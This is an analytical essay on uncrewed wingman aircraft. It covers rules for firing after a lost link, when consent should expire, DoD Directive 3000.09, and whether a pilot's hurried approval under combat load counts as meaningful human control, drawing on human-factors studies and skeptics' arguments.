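The most familiar option is to fly home. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Future Force* lists return-to-base software for lost links among the automatic functions that remotely controlled aircraft already have. Returning to base is usually sensible for a surveillance drone, but in an air battle it would let an enemy remove wingmen from the fight by jamming them for long enough. A wingman flying home without communicating is also in danger from its own side, especially if its transponder has failed too. Agreed return routes would help friendly crews recognize it, but an enemy who discovered the routes could wait along them.

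Russia and Ukraine have already used drones that continue an attack without a link. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, operators chose the final targets at Russian airfields, and the drones could keep adjusting their paths after losing the signal, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The paper also cites Ukrainian intelligence on the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can reportedly choose and attack targets on its own when jamming prevents radio control. These cases are better evidence about jamming than any range test, but both involve one-way weapons, and a parked bomber is much easier to track than a fighter.

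Self-defense can range from avoiding a threat to attacking it. In the July 2026 test, Shield AI and L3Harris used the Hivemind software to detect threats from their radio emissions and reroute an aircraft without human input (Shield AI, 2026). A wingman could also turn away from a missile or jam its radar. Shooting at the aircraft that launched the missile is a much bigger step, because the software would have to choose a target by itself.

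### One engagement with the link cut at five moments

Suppose a hostile aircraft appears 80 kilometers from a wingman and they approach each other at 1,900 kilometers per hour. At 70 kilometers, the pilot assigns the hostile aircraft as a target, and at 45 kilometers, the pilot consents to one missile. The wingman gets into position and fires at 35 kilometers, 19 seconds after the consent. The missile needs corrections for another 20 seconds.

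Under a strict rule, the wingman can fire only if its link is working at the moment of release. The alternative is to let it fire without a link if the pilot has already given consent and that consent hasn't expired.

| When the link fails | Strict rule | Consent stands | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any order | Wait at an agreed point, then go home | Same | One aircraft fewer in the fight |
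| On patrol | Keep patrolling or leave, without shooting | Same | A hostile aircraft can fly through the patrol area |
| After the target is assigned | Follow the target or turn away, without shooting | Same, unless the order included consent | The wingman may be near an armed enemy it can't attack |
| After consent, before release | Don't fire | Fire if the consent is still valid | A lost shot under the strict rule; a shot nobody can cancel under the other |
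| After launch | Keep guiding the missile | Same | Nobody can call off the attack |

If the link fails before the pilot has ordered an attack, the rules bar the wingman from attacking because the pilot has not consented. A wingman on patrol might therefore find an obvious target and have to let it pass. The pilot could prevent this by giving the wingman standing permission to attack anything that enters the area, but it would then be operating as an autonomous weapon.

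If the link is lost after the target is assigned, the wingman's response depends largely on what the order meant. If the pilot ordered an intercept, the wingman has no permission to fire. It could keep following the target in case the link returns, at the risk of getting shot down. Turning away is safer for the wingman but leaves the formation less protected. If the pilot ordered an attack and the order included consent to fire, the wingman could fire under the second rule. The period in which the two rules produce different results would then last 66 seconds instead of 19.

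If the link is lost after the pilot approves a shot but before the wingman fires, a strict rule would make the wingman hold fire. The enemy can then prevent an approved shot by jamming the link for a few seconds. Letting the wingman fire on the earlier approval solves that problem, but the pilot can't correct a mistake while the link is down. For example, an air battle manager might tell the pilot five seconds after the approval that the target is friendly. The pilot would press the button to hold fire, but the command wouldn't reach the wingman, which would shoot anyway.

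In a fight against a capable enemy, letting the pilot's consent stand briefly after the link is lost seems the better choice if the pilot has looked at the target recently and the wingman has tracked it without a break. This is harder to justify when many friendly aircraft are nearby or when the target threatens nobody. A commander could therefore choose the rule for each mission, as long as every pilot knows which rule the wingmen are following.

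If a wingman loses its link to the pilot after launching a missile, it should normally keep sending the missile corrections under either rule, because without them the missile might home in on a different aircraft. If the wingman's software finds strong evidence that the target is friendly, it could steer the missile away from all known aircraft, provided the missile can accept such a command.

A wingman's link to its missile can fail separately from its link to the fighter. L3Harris (2023) advertises weapon datalinks meant to keep working from release to impact despite jamming. Some work beyond line of sight, so a more distant aircraft could perhaps take over guiding the missile if the wingman were destroyed.

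### The directive's rule and the promise of control "at all times"

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications were degraded or lost, such a weapon could not choose and attack a target that an authorized human had not already selected.

In the example, the 2012 rule would forbid the wingman to attack a new aircraft it finds on patrol. It would not forbid an attack on the assigned target, even if the link failed before the pilot gave separate consent to release the missile, because the rule covered only the choice of target.

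The 2023 version omits the explicit sentence. The change may be smaller than it looks, because a semi-autonomous weapon is still defined as one that attacks only targets an operator has selected. A wingman designed to choose new targets whenever it lost its link would have an autonomous mode and would normally need senior review. But engineers now have to work this out from the definitions, whereas the older text stated it. The Pentagon could easily restore the sentence in its pending revision.

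The 2023 version of the directive adds a geographic limit on attacks to the earlier version's time limit. Once an attack runs past its intended time or area, a wingman without a link has to stop, because it can't get further input from its operator. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes the change in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He also writes that the Pentagon softened the surrounding language. Testing now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons behave this way, where it previously had to "ensure" it.

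#### A defensive shot without a link

The directive waives senior design review for operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. On first reading, this exemption appears to cover a wingman that shoots at an aircraft attacking it while its link is down.

However, the operator of such a weapon must be able to intervene even after a failure, and the Department of Defense counts degraded communications and jamming as causes of failure. A wingman that can still fire after losing its only link doesn't seem to meet that requirement, because nobody can intervene. The directive also says that minimizing failures doesn't mean never attacking targets, so officials could argue that some risk is acceptable, but they would still have to explain how the operator was supervising the wingman.

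#### What the Air Force can promise

The U.S. Air Force said in its July 2026 statement on the first live shot that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times." If control means being able to change what the wingman does, the operator loses it when jamming blocks every message.

The Air Force may have meant that a human always remains responsible and that the wingman stays within limits a human has set. That reading allows for a lost link, but it makes the statement a much weaker promise. The statement may also have described only the test, where the operator presumably had a working link. The separate promise that a human decides on every weapon release is easier to keep, because a wingman that fires ten seconds after losing its link can still be carrying out a human decision, even though the human no longer controls it.

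A Defense Department official made an even broader claim in June 2026, saying in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities." This is hard to reconcile with the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Air Force could give a clearer answer by publishing what its wingmen may do in each row of the table above.

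### When consent should expire

Just Security gives an example of how approval for an attack can become outdated. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It isn't clear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or who would be responsible for an unlawful attack.

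The problem is worse in the air, where an aircraft flying at 950 kilometers per hour covers more than 300 kilometers in 20 minutes. Even a short gap matters if the wingman loses track of its target. After ten seconds, the target could be anywhere within 2.6 kilometers of its last known position, and after a minute, anywhere within 16 kilometers, an area 36 times as large. If friendly aircraft are scattered at random, with an average of one per 2,500 square kilometers, the chance that at least one is inside the area rises from about 1 percent to 27 percent.

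A time limit alone is therefore a poor way to end the pilot's consent to fire. The wingman should also cancel that consent if the target leaves the approved area, if the track breaks for more than a few seconds, or if it receives a friendly transponder reply. The consent should also cover only a fixed number of missiles, so that a miss doesn't lead to further shots that nobody expected.

The time limit is still necessary because the reason for attacking can disappear without any change the wingman can detect. The pilot may learn that a ceasefire has begun, or that the track belongs to an ally with a broken transponder. In the example, the wingman needed 19 seconds to get into position, so a 30-second limit would leave some margin. A five-minute limit would save the pilot from renewing the approval, but the wingman could then act on a judgment made before the two aircraft would have met.

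### How a wingman rejects a stale or forged order

An order can also reach the wingman after the order meant to replace it. Suppose the pilot sends order 41, "attack target 1," and then order 42, "hold fire." Order 41 goes through a satellite and is delayed, so order 42, sent directly by radio, arrives first. A wingman that always obeyed the latest message to arrive would hold fire and then attack.

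Each order should carry a number, the time it was sent and the time it expires, so that the wingman doesn't act on an outdated one. After receiving order 42, the wingman would reject order 41 because its number is lower. The numbers also protect against an enemy who records a genuine order and transmits it again. An order to hold fire should probably stay in force until the pilot cancels it, since a wingman that has lost its link should not start shooting again just because time has passed.

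An enemy could also forge an order with a new number. To detect this, the fighter's radio can attach a code calculated from the message and a secret key. The wingman repeats the calculation and ignores the order if the codes don't match. With a 64-bit code, an enemy has about a one in 18 billion billion chance of guessing it on one try. BANSHEE also checks a radio's identity before admitting it to the group, according to L3Harris.

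These protections fail if an enemy obtains the keys, perhaps from a crashed wingman. Hayhurst and colleagues also warn that future quantum computers could break the public-key encryption now in wide use, and that China could save intercepted data to decrypt later. They recommend newer methods designed to withstand such computers. An enemy would gain little from reading a years-old attack order, but could do great harm by forging a new one if wingmen still used the old methods.

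In a June letter about the directive's revision, Gallego (2026) suggested a motive for such an attack. If US weapons harmed allied forces or civilians, the host country might restrict American bases or flights. An enemy could therefore gain much more from causing one friendly-fire incident than from destroying one aircraft.

### Avoiding collisions without a link

A wingman that stops shooting is still flying close to other jets and can collide with them. The Marine Corps has been experimenting with XQ-58A Valkyries alongside F-35s, and avoiding collisions between drones and crewed aircraft is still difficult, according to TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don’t Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge*.

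While the link works, the aircraft can exchange positions and planned turns. Without it, the simplest precaution against a collision is to keep them at different altitudes. The pilot might plan to stay above 9,000 meters while any wingman that loses its link descends below 8,000. Each aircraft can measure its altitude from air pressure, which radio jamming doesn't affect. But a descending wingman could hit another aircraft underneath it, and a pilot avoiding a missile may have to dive below 8,000 meters.

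Horizontal separation is less dependable. If jamming also blocks GPS, the wingman must estimate its position from its own motion sensors, and good systems of this kind typically drift about a nautical mile (1.9 kilometers) an hour. L3Harris lists relative navigation without GPS as a future addition to BANSHEE, but it would presumably work only if the radios could receive each other's signals.

A wingman that loses its link could use cameras or radar to detect nearby aircraft, but radar transmissions reveal its position and cameras are of little use in cloud. Rejoining the fighter is therefore one of the riskier choices, because the wingman has to approach an aircraft whose pilot may not know it is coming. It would be safer to wait at an agreed distance and altitude until the pilot sees it or the link returns.

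## Whether consent given under combat load is a real decision

The wingman's software can log exactly when a pilot gives release consent, but not whether the pilot judged the target or just touched the screen to clear a message. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) told diplomats in Geneva that pressing a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness," isn't human control in any substantive sense.

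A pilot whose consent under combat load is not a real decision is usually said to lack "meaningful human control." The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and governments have argued about its meaning since. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warned that without a clear definition it could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase."

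### Four tests

After looking at how militaries use existing weapons, Horowitz and Scharre suggested three components of meaningful control: operators make informed, conscious decisions; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure the attack is lawful; and the weapon's design and testing, along with the operators' training, give them effective control over it. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* adds that a person supervising an autonomous system needs a way to intervene and enough time to do it.

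For a pilot who has to approve a wingman's shot, these ideas suggest four tests:

1. The pilot knows what the target is and what evidence makes it hostile.
2. The pilot understands what the wingman will do once it has approval.
3. The pilot has time to refuse.
4. The pilot sometimes does refuse, and mostly when the request is wrong.

Refusals aren't on either list. They are worth adding because researchers can count them, whereas they can't observe knowledge and understanding directly.

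The count has to distinguish correct refusals from mistaken ones. Suppose wingmen make 100 requests to fire and 10 are mistakes. A pilot who refuses 13 at random will still approve about nine of the mistakes. Another pilot who also refuses 13 might catch eight of the mistakes and approve only two. To tell these pilots apart, researchers would have to plant wrong requests in a simulator and see which ones each pilot refuses.

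Testers would need to plant quite a few mistakes in the simulator. A pilot who catches all 20 planted mistakes could still, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, be missing up to 14 percent of them in the long run. But if mistakes are too common, pilots will be more suspicious in the simulator than they would be in an aircraft.

### Eighteen seconds for each request

The time a pilot has to refuse depends on the geometry of the fight. In this illustration, two formations close at 1,000 knots (about 1,850 kilometers per hour), and the wingmen's requests to shoot have to be settled while the range falls from 40 to 20 nautical miles. Covering those 20 miles takes

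20 ÷ 1,000 hours = 0.02 hours = 72 seconds.

If the pilot spends half of that time on the fighter itself, 36 seconds remain. If two wingmen each request one shot, the pilot has 18 seconds for each request.

| Situation | Time for each request |
|---|---|
| Two requests between 40 and 20 miles | 18 seconds |
| Four requests, from more wingmen or more missiles | 9 seconds |
| Two requests, with 15 seconds of the wingmen's share lost to escaping a missile | 10.5 seconds |
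| Two requests, starting at 60 miles instead of 40 | 36 seconds |

These numbers hold only if the pilot can divide attention evenly. Both requests might arrive at once, or during one of the workload peaks that Andrews and colleagues found when a radio call came in. But a pilot who has been watching a target for several minutes may need only a few seconds to decide. The last row suggests that earlier detection would help more than a faster touchscreen, if the wingman can show the pilot useful evidence at that range.

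A pilot has the same 18 seconds to veto. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) asks whether a human really controls a weapon that allows only a very short time to override it, and points out that the answer isn't purely technical. The operator also needs to know what would justify an override. A pilot who has to work that out during the 18 seconds will probably run out of time.

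### French aircrew and the ten-second limit

The closest published test of such a request comes from the French air force's academy. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026), 40 military aircrew flew a fighter at low altitude in virtual reality for 15 minutes. Every 90 seconds, the cockpit displayed a picture like the view from a targeting pod, with a statement about the target's position relative to another object. The statement represented a drone's proposal, and the aircrew had up to ten seconds to judge whether it was correct.

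On the first flight, the aircrew were wrong about half the time, about as often as someone guessing would be, because half the statements were false.

Eighteen of them then practiced on an ordinary computer for 45 minutes, judging 160 examples and learning after each one whether they had been right. Everyone flew again the next day.

| | Wrong, first flight | Wrong, second flight | Average answer time, first flight | Average answer time, second flight |
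|---|---|---|---|---|
| With training | 48% | 25% | 7.5 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Without training | 51% | 43% | 7.9 seconds | 7.1 seconds |

Halving the errors is a very good result for only 45 minutes of training. An answer in six to eight seconds would also fit within an 18-second limit and leave time for a second judgment of the same kind.

A quarter of the answers were still wrong. If a pilot made errors at that rate on both mistaken and correct requests, then out of 100 requests, 10 of them mistaken, the pilot would stop seven or eight wrong shots and block 22 or 23 right ones. A squadron losing aircraft because of blocked shots might tell its pilots to approve everything. That could be the right decision in a desperate fight, but the approvals would then be a formality.

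This calculation isn't a forecast. The task was about spatial relationships, not whether an aircraft was hostile, and Hurault and colleagues don't separate wrong approvals from wrong refusals. The aircrew were about 24 years old on average, so most were probably early in their careers.

Both groups rated their workload lower on the second flight, by similar amounts, but only the trained group had become significantly more accurate. Pilots who say that handling requests has become easier may therefore not have become better at it.

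### The CAE experiment with wrong confidence scores

Scielzo and Lin studied what people do when the wingmen's assessment of a target is wrong. Both work for CAE, which makes flight simulators, sells military training, and paid for the study.

Twenty-eight people took part in the study. Half were military pilots averaging about 1,600 flying hours, in aircraft including the F-16, F-15 and F-35, and the other half had little or no flying experience. Each person flew four missions of up to 15 minutes in an F-16 simulator while directing four collaborative combat aircraft from a tablet. The goal was to destroy enemy air defenses. Each mission had five ground tracks, and participants had to attack the real targets and ignore the decoys.

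The tablet showed a confidence score from 0 to 100 percent for each track, based on the wingmen's combined sensors. Under the rules of engagement, participants were to treat a score above 80 percent as a recommendation to attack. They could also check the score against each wingman's sensor data. To add workload, some missions included fishing boats that turned hostile, and the participant had to fly around them.

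The experimenters made about half of the scores misleading. One mission had only good scores and another only bad ones. In a third, the first three were bad and the last two good, and in the remaining mission the first three were good and the last two bad. (This follows the results section of the paper. The table of the experiment's design gives a different order for two of the missions.)

#### Compliance and accuracy

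Participants followed more of the recommendations and classified more tracks correctly in missions with good scores, or good scores at the start, than in the others. Differences between the missions explained more than half of the variation in both measures, a large effect for an experiment with people.

The drop in compliance is encouraging, since it means the participants weren't approving everything. The drop in accuracy matters more for release consent. Although the sensor data was one touch away, bad scores misled participants often enough to reduce their accuracy considerably. Scielzo and Lin don't report how often participants opened that data, so it isn't clear whether they failed to check or checked and still got it wrong. An engineer would make the check quicker to fix the first problem and make the evidence clearer to fix the second.

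Participants had two advantages that a pilot in combat would lack. First, a report on the tablet showed after each decision whether they had been right, so they could discover within minutes that the scores were unreliable. A pilot who shoots at a distant aircraft might not learn what it was until after landing. Second, errors were frequent, which keeps people alert. If a real wingman were wrong once in 50 requests instead of once in two, its pilot would have much less reason to check.

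#### Trust and first impressions

Participants used the tablet during the flight to rate their trust from 1 to 5. Trust averaged 3.82 in missions that began with good scores and 2.37 in those that began with bad ones. It didn't change significantly when the quality of the scores changed partway through a mission.

This may be the most important result for a real fight. A wingman's sensors could work well on the way to the enemy and then begin to fail as jamming and deception increase. If pilots judge the wingman by the first part of the flight, their trust will be highest just as its information gets worse. A pilot could also ignore good warnings because of an early fault.

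Trust scores collected during the flight had no significant relationship with performance. In a questionnaire after each mission, however, people who rated the wingmen as more trustworthy also tended to follow more recommendations and classify tracks more accurately. Asking pilots during a fight how much they trust a wingman is therefore probably a poor way to tell whether they are about to make a mistake.

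#### Workload

The experiment provides little evidence about consent under heavy load. Scielzo and Lin suspect that avoiding the boats wasn't demanding enough. People who reported more workload performed significantly worse in only one mission. In that mission they also followed fewer recommendations, the opposite of what one would expect if busy people simply accept whatever the software proposes. But the mission began with three bad scores, and people who distrusted the scores may have worked harder as a result.

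The compliance and accuracy results also combine fighter pilots with people who had hardly flown. The pilots were slightly more trusting of technology in general (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5). Fighter pilot training evidently doesn't guarantee skepticism about machines, though the pilots were also about 17 years older on average.

### How often people check before they agree

An earlier CAE experiment did measure whether people checked the software's suggestions. In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) had 28 people use four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. The software suggested routes, some of which led through smoke or out of the search area. Participants could look at a suggestion before deciding, or accept or reject it unseen.

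Participants looked at 81 percent of the 841 sets of suggestions before deciding, and accepted only 23 sets without looking. After looking, they accepted good routes far more often than poor ones. So people don't always approve by habit, even when the interface has a button for approving.

However, these participants had a minute to answer, sat at a desk and weren't flying anything. Hartzler and colleagues attributed the frequent checking to low workload, and they expected that continuous overload would force people to accept suggestions they didn't trust. Nobody has published the same count for pilots who have 18 seconds to decide while a missile approaches.

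In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, 30 pilots flying simulated descents had to agree to actions that the aircraft's automation proposed in response to instructions from air traffic control. Each of the eight descents contained a conflict, such as incompatible goals in the instruction or a faulty way of carrying it out. The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the action go ahead, especially when they were short of time. They did worst when the automation did more than they expected.

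A pilot who approves a wingman's attack could easily be surprised by what else the software does. For example, the pilot approves a shot at one aircraft, and the software also moves the second wingman or chooses a path across the fighter's nose. The pilot may have judged the target correctly without understanding what the approval would set in motion.

Experienced pilots can notice when a particular wingman is unreliable, at least when that is their job. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an Air Force experiment in which 13 fighter pilots monitored four simulated CCAs for errors and chose one to strike a ground target. In four of the six scenarios, one CCA was faulty. The pilots trusted that one less without losing trust in the others, but it increased their workload. This is encouraging for flying with several wingmen, but it also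 means that a faulty one takes attention away from requests by the others.

### What pilots can learn about the software

Pilots can trust an uncrewed wingman too little as well as too much. In 2022, the president of an autonomy company told Penney that military operators "just don't trust the systems." A pilot who refuses every request is no better at judging them than one who approves them all. Researchers therefore aim for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well the software performs.

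DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program tried to measure pilots' trust in software during dogfights. A pilot sat in an aircraft that software was supposed to fly, did other combat tasks and could take over at any time. In a slide presentation on the method, Taylor proposed judging trust from pilots' heart rate, eye movements and behavior, such as when they took control and how much attention they gave their other tasks. The researchers would then compare that trust with a separate estimate of how well the software performs in similar situations.

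In a related experiment, nine pilots flew nine short live dogfight scenarios while supervising software that controlled their aircraft. The researchers recorded how often the pilots looked over to check the software and when they disengaged it (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022, *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*). These are much better measures of trust than pilots' opinions. But the researchers still couldn't say whether a given amount of trust was too much, too little or about right, because that also depends on how good the software was.

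A more recent paper, *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), partly funded by the program, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between monitoring the autonomy and their other tasks. In live maneuvers, pilots with the system performed better, reported more trust and had a lower workload. The autonomous agents' control of the aircraft was simulated, so the pilots weren't depending on real combat software. A similar system might show a pilot which wingman's request deserves a closer look.

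In the program's best-known flights, AI flew the X-62A VISTA test aircraft against a crewed F-16. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that officials called the results impressive but withheld the AI's win-loss record for security reasons. That secrecy is understandable, but without such figures outsiders can't tell how much to trust the software.

A pilot sitting in an aircraft that software is flying feels every turn and can see the opponent through the canopy, while a pilot directing a wingman 40 kilometers away sees only a symbol move. Air Combat Evolution's methods could be useful for collaborative combat aircraft, but its results on trust may not carry over.

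Researchers will also have to observe how pilots use the wingmen instead of relying on questionnaires. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, compared 17 military aviators' stated trust in automation with their use of it in a multitasking test, and concluded that stated trust alone couldn't predict use.

#### Debriefing with ARCADE

A pilot can learn more about a wingman after landing, when there is time. ARCADE is MIT Lincoln Laboratory's assistant for questioning a wingman's behavior in a debrief. It grew out of a research project on aligning people's expectations with a machine's behavior, which the researchers began after seeing how a Reaper unit used debriefs to improve its teamwork. Jeff Groll, a former fighter pilot on the team, says pilots could find the same answers in the raw data, but a debrief may involve dozens of such questions.

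This could help pilots meet the second test, understanding what a wingman will do, especially if they had to write down why it turned away or chose one target over another before asking ARCADE. They should then compare their explanation with the flight data, not just with ARCADE's explanation. The squadron would soon know which behaviors its pilots could predict and which still surprised them, but it would have to repeat the exercise after every major software update.

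### The skeptics' case

Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, sets out five levels of control, from a human who deliberates about a target before starting any attack to a weapon that attacks without human involvement. At the middle level, a program selects a target and a human must approve it. A pilot is in this position when an uncrewed wingman finds an aircraft and needs approval to fire. Sharkey considers this level unacceptable, along with one that gives the human only a short time to veto an attack. He chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns for limits on such weapons.

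The argument depends on the difference between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. Automatic thinking is good for riding a bicycle, but it leads people to jump to conclusions, invent intentions to fit a story, favor suggestions they have already received and overlook missing evidence. Deliberation can correct these errors, but stress and hurry disrupt it. A pilot shown a red symbol may therefore feel certain without wondering whether the target's transponder could be broken.

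Sharkey cites an experiment by Cummings with an interface for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, people who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate. Sharkey also blames the pressure to veto quickly for two shootdowns during the Iraq war, in which the Patriot missile system destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Other things went wrong in those shootdowns too, so they are weaker evidence than the experiment.

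If Sharkey is right, Lt. Gen. Cropsey's goal of making lethal decisions "largely intuitive" is dangerous. Trevithick reports that Cropsey also wants "faster, better, more lethal decisions." Cropsey may only mean that the display should be easy to understand, which would leave the pilot more of the 18 seconds to think. But a display that makes the answer feel obvious could lead the pilot to think less, and it might be hard to tell the two kinds of display apart in a demonstration.

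Even a diligent pilot can start approving requests out of habit. Suppose 99 requests in 100 are right. Checking all 100 for 18 seconds each would take half an hour and catch at most one mistake, and the pilot would be less likely to notice an incoming missile while checking. Many sensible people would stop checking, and nothing would go wrong for a long time.

#### Who takes the blame

Horowitz and Scharre describe the fear of an "accountability gap," in which a weapon's software attacks the wrong target and nobody is responsible because nobody chose that target. Requiring a pilot's approval appears to close the gap, because the log records who approved a bad shot.

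A pilot who approves an attack may have had very little control over it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) identify three purposes of human control: preventing unlawful attacks, making accountability possible and ensuring that a moral agent makes the decision. A hurried approval may serve only the second, and serve it badly, because it identifies someone to blame who had no fair chance to prevent the mistake. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) compares this kind of arrangement to a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its passenger in difficult traffic. A person is not in control if the design allows them neither the time nor the awareness to act.

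A pilot who ignored a clear warning on the screen deserves blame. But if the score was wrong and the evidence was two menus away, more of the responsibility belongs to the people who designed and accepted the interface, and to the commander who sent one pilot out with more wingmen than anyone could supervise. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need a recording of what the pilot's screen showed at the moment of consent and how long the request had been there.

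### How well the replies hold up

Defenders of the Air Force's approach can point out that pilots already fire at targets they have never seen, using tracks from other aircraft. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of a pilot who has only seconds to fire beyond visual range, relying entirely on sensors and computers. They consider this meaningful human control, and it is hard to disagree without condemning most air combat of the past few decades.

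This reply refutes the idea that a pilot must identify every target personally, but it does much less to answer the worry about time. The pilot in their example is deciding about one aircraft's missile and has usually been following the fight that led to the shot. A pilot with wingmen must make several such decisions, about targets that may be in different parts of the sky, at times set largely by the software. Existing practice also isn't safe enough to serve as proof. In 1994, F-15 pilots shot down two Black Hawks despite having more time than pilots will have for most wingmen's requests.

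A human wingman may shoot after only a few words from the flight lead, and nobody calls that a failure of human control, but the wingman is a second decision-maker. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes an aviator's wings as a symbol of institutional trust, earned by meeting the standards of a well-understood process. An uncrewed wingman has no such officer aboard to question the lead's decision, which is a reason to ask more of the pilot's consent.

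Heller (2023) objects more broadly that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal human who sees accurately, reasons calmly and is never afraid. He argues that decades of psychological research show real people in combat are nothing like this, and he expects autonomous weapons eventually to follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do. He may well be right about the comparison, and the French aircrew's first flight certainly reflects poorly on human judgment. But his argument supports letting good software decide. It doesn't show that a pilot who approves the software's choice without examining it has made the human decision the Air Force has promised.

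The best reply to doubts about consent under combat load is that people can make many of the important decisions before the fight. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control* gives the example of a torpedo, which only carries out a moral decision its crew made before launch. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives" to keep people responsible for actions too fast to supervise. *Human-Machine Interfaces* (2022), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counts limits on a weapon's settings and on where it operates as forms of human control, alongside what an operator does during use.

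Planners have hours to set such limits and are not under fire. They could forbid a wingman from firing outside a certain area or within 10 kilometers of a friendly track, or from requesting a shot based on a single sensor. The software would then filter out the worst requests before the pilot saw them. The pilot could spend the remaining 18 seconds on one question, such as whether anything suggests the aircraft isn't hostile.

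The limits planners set for an uncrewed wingman can't ensure that its software identifies aircraft correctly. A rule about friendly tracks, for example, doesn't protect a friendly aircraft that the software has marked as an enemy. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) notes that control over a projectile depends on the time between the decision and its effects, and on what might change in between. Planners set a wingman's limits before they know its targets, whereas a torpedo's crew usually knows the target at launch.

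Advance limits therefore work well for narrowing the pilot's decision but poorly for replacing it. They also spread responsibility more fairly. The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control, anyway* imagines a strike that kills six noncombatants and argues that it is a mistake to ask only about the operator's control, because designers and campaign planners had control earlier. After an uncrewed wingman's bad shot, investigators should ask who chose the limits, who tested the confidence score, and who approved the shot.
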